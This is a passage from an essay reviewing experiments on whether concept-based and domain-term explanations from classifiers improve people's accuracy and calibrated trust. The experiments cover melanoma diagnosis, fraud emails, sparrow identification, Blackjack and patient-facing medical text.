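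In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) did find an improvement in accuracy. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 pictures, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, or a little under half a picture more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

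The follow-up paper suggests several reasons for the different result. The new classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each diagnosis. They also saw only the criterion the classifier was most confident about, while the earlier system showed all the criteria it had predicted. If this last change explains the result, experts may benefit from domain terms mainly when they see very few terms at once.

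But the follow-up has the same order problem, because every dermatologist saw the pictures first without explanations and then with them. Chanda and colleagues doubt that the dermatologists remembered the pictures, citing research in radiology. Practice or a second look could still have helped, and no comparison group diagnosed the pictures twice without explanations. Both experiments also added the terms and the outlines together, so neither can separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of pointing at the right spot.

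### Emails, sparrows and card games

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, avoid the problem with order by giving each person only one kind of help. In their first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In their second, 342 people sorted pictures of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items and got no feedback. The concept bottleneck models used only six concepts, well below the 32 that most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants would accept, and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

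| Correct answers | No help | Class only | Class and concepts | Class and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The effect of concepts is best measured against people who saw only the class. The differences between these groups were two to four percentage points, and none was statistically significant. For sparrows, people with concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while people with only the class did not. But a direct comparison between concepts and the class alone found no significant difference, so the sparrow result isn't evidence that concepts help more.

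Two results favored concept explanations. When the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts got 68% of the answers right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the class. For sparrows, people who changed at least one concept during the study got 86% right, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the class (p = 0.049). But about a third of those who could edit concepts never did, and those who did may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive participants made no difference in the email study. This weakens the objection, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

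The way people edited concepts helps explain the results. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. The sparrow concepts included "striped chest", which people can check against the picture. The email concepts included "operational tone" and "time pressure", which are ordinary words, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an email has an operational tone.

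Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. This is plausible, but the two studies differed in both task difficulty and concept clarity, so they can't show which matters more.

A smaller experiment with easily checked concepts had a similar result. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The overall improvement was just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Letting players edit the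 concepts brought no significant further improvement.

### Terms for experts and terms for patients

The melanoma criteria also include "polymorphous vessels" and "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin". A dermatologist can look for these in a picture, but a patient learns little more from them than from "image_embedding_973", except perhaps that the finding could be serious.

The benefit of explanations may depend on expertise, even among clinicians. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin with a special magnifier) gained more from explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also got explanations. The overall correlation with experience was weak (0.2), and the follow-up found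 none. However, the follow-up measured experience in years as a dermatologist, and a dermatologist can practise for many years without using a dermoscope much.

Experts also don't always apply their shared vocabulary the same way. When pairs of clinicians chose criteria for the same picture, their choices overlapped by only 0.28 on average, where 1 means identical. The classifier's choices overlapped with the clinicians' by almost the same amount (0.27). An explanation can therefore use a dermatologist's own words and still describe the lesion differently than that dermatologist would.

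In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024), cancer patients in focus groups found ChatGPT's answers hard to understand, partly because they contained so much medical jargon. This supports Nahar and colleagues' criticism of unexplained medical terms in developers' explanations, which they made without asking any patients. It also shows that using a language model doesn't guarantee plain language.

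Domain vocabulary doesn't help all non-experts, if "non-expert" means anyone without machine-learning training. Whether a term is useful depends more on whether the particular reader can connect it to something they know or can see. Most people have never heard of Le Conte's sparrow, but they can check whether a bird has a striped chest. Similarly, a patient knows her own weight but probably not her creatinine level. An ontology could in principle offer each reader a suitable term, such as "irregular blood vessels" in place of "polymorphous vessels".

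How an explanation presents a term may matter more than whether the term is suitable. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, showed explanations of a cancer-risk calculator to members of the public and medical students. They compared SHAP charts with charts and texts from a simpler method called Occlusion-1. People rated their own comprehension higher and reported more trust with Occlusion-1, but the format often mattered more than the content.

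### When a familiar explanation persuades too well

Over-reliance means following a classifier when it is wrong. Explanations in familiar terms could encourage it, because people may feel less need to check an explanation that sounds like a colleague's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a system's predictions, even incorrect ones.

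Physicians have raised the same concern. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, they unanimously rejected a rule-based explanation. They thought it made the model look simpler than it was, and two of them wrote that it conveyed "false security". They also worried that less experienced users would learn unvalidated medical rules from it. This was their opinion of how others would react, and the designers dropped the rules without showing them to the nurses.

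In Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment, clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the classifier's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation and 67.9% when they did. This increase could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). When clinician and classifier agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the classifier slightly more if both had also chosen similar criteria. The correlation was only 0.09, so there is little evidence here that reasoning like their own has a large effect on clinicians' trust. More worryingly, clinicians trusted the classifier just as much when it reported low certainty as when it reported high certainty (trust scores of 6.96 and 6.95).

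Agreeing with a classifier more often can be reasonable. This classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test set, while the clinicians reached 66% alone and 73% with its help, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its diagnosis. For the group as a whole, too little reliance may have caused more errors than too much, although a missed melanoma can still seriously harm an individual patient.

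Furby and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether editing concepts makes people more critical of a model. In their Blackjack games, players agreed with the model more often when they had edited concepts (87%) than when they had not (77%), without a significant gain in accuracy, which the researchers see as a sign of over-trust. They also gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a similar tool for skin pictures. The clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they edited concepts and 82% of the others. Because the model was correct on 70% of the pictures, the researchers conclude that editing helped the clinicians trust it the right amount. But the clinicians may have edited concepts mainly where they already doubted the diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 78% whether or not they edited.

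Wrong explanations are more clearly harmful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites experiments in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In one experiment on architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards when working on their own.

Explanations can also protect people from a classifier's mistakes, as they did in the email study. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also reports that in some radiology-report tasks where lay readers and the AI had both been wrong, the readers switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one. Bogani and colleagues also found that people who had edited concepts were slightly less inclined to think the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the class. They suspect that noticing wrong concepts reduced trust.

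These results fit together if the effect depends on whether readers can check the concepts. Someone who sees that the model has missed a striped chest has a reason to doubt its answer, but a patient who can't recognise polymorphous vessels can't tell whether the model has identified them correctly, and a busy expert may not look. Even careful checking only catches wrong concepts. If the model identifies every concept correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them, the reader will find no error in the concepts and may trust the wrong answer more.
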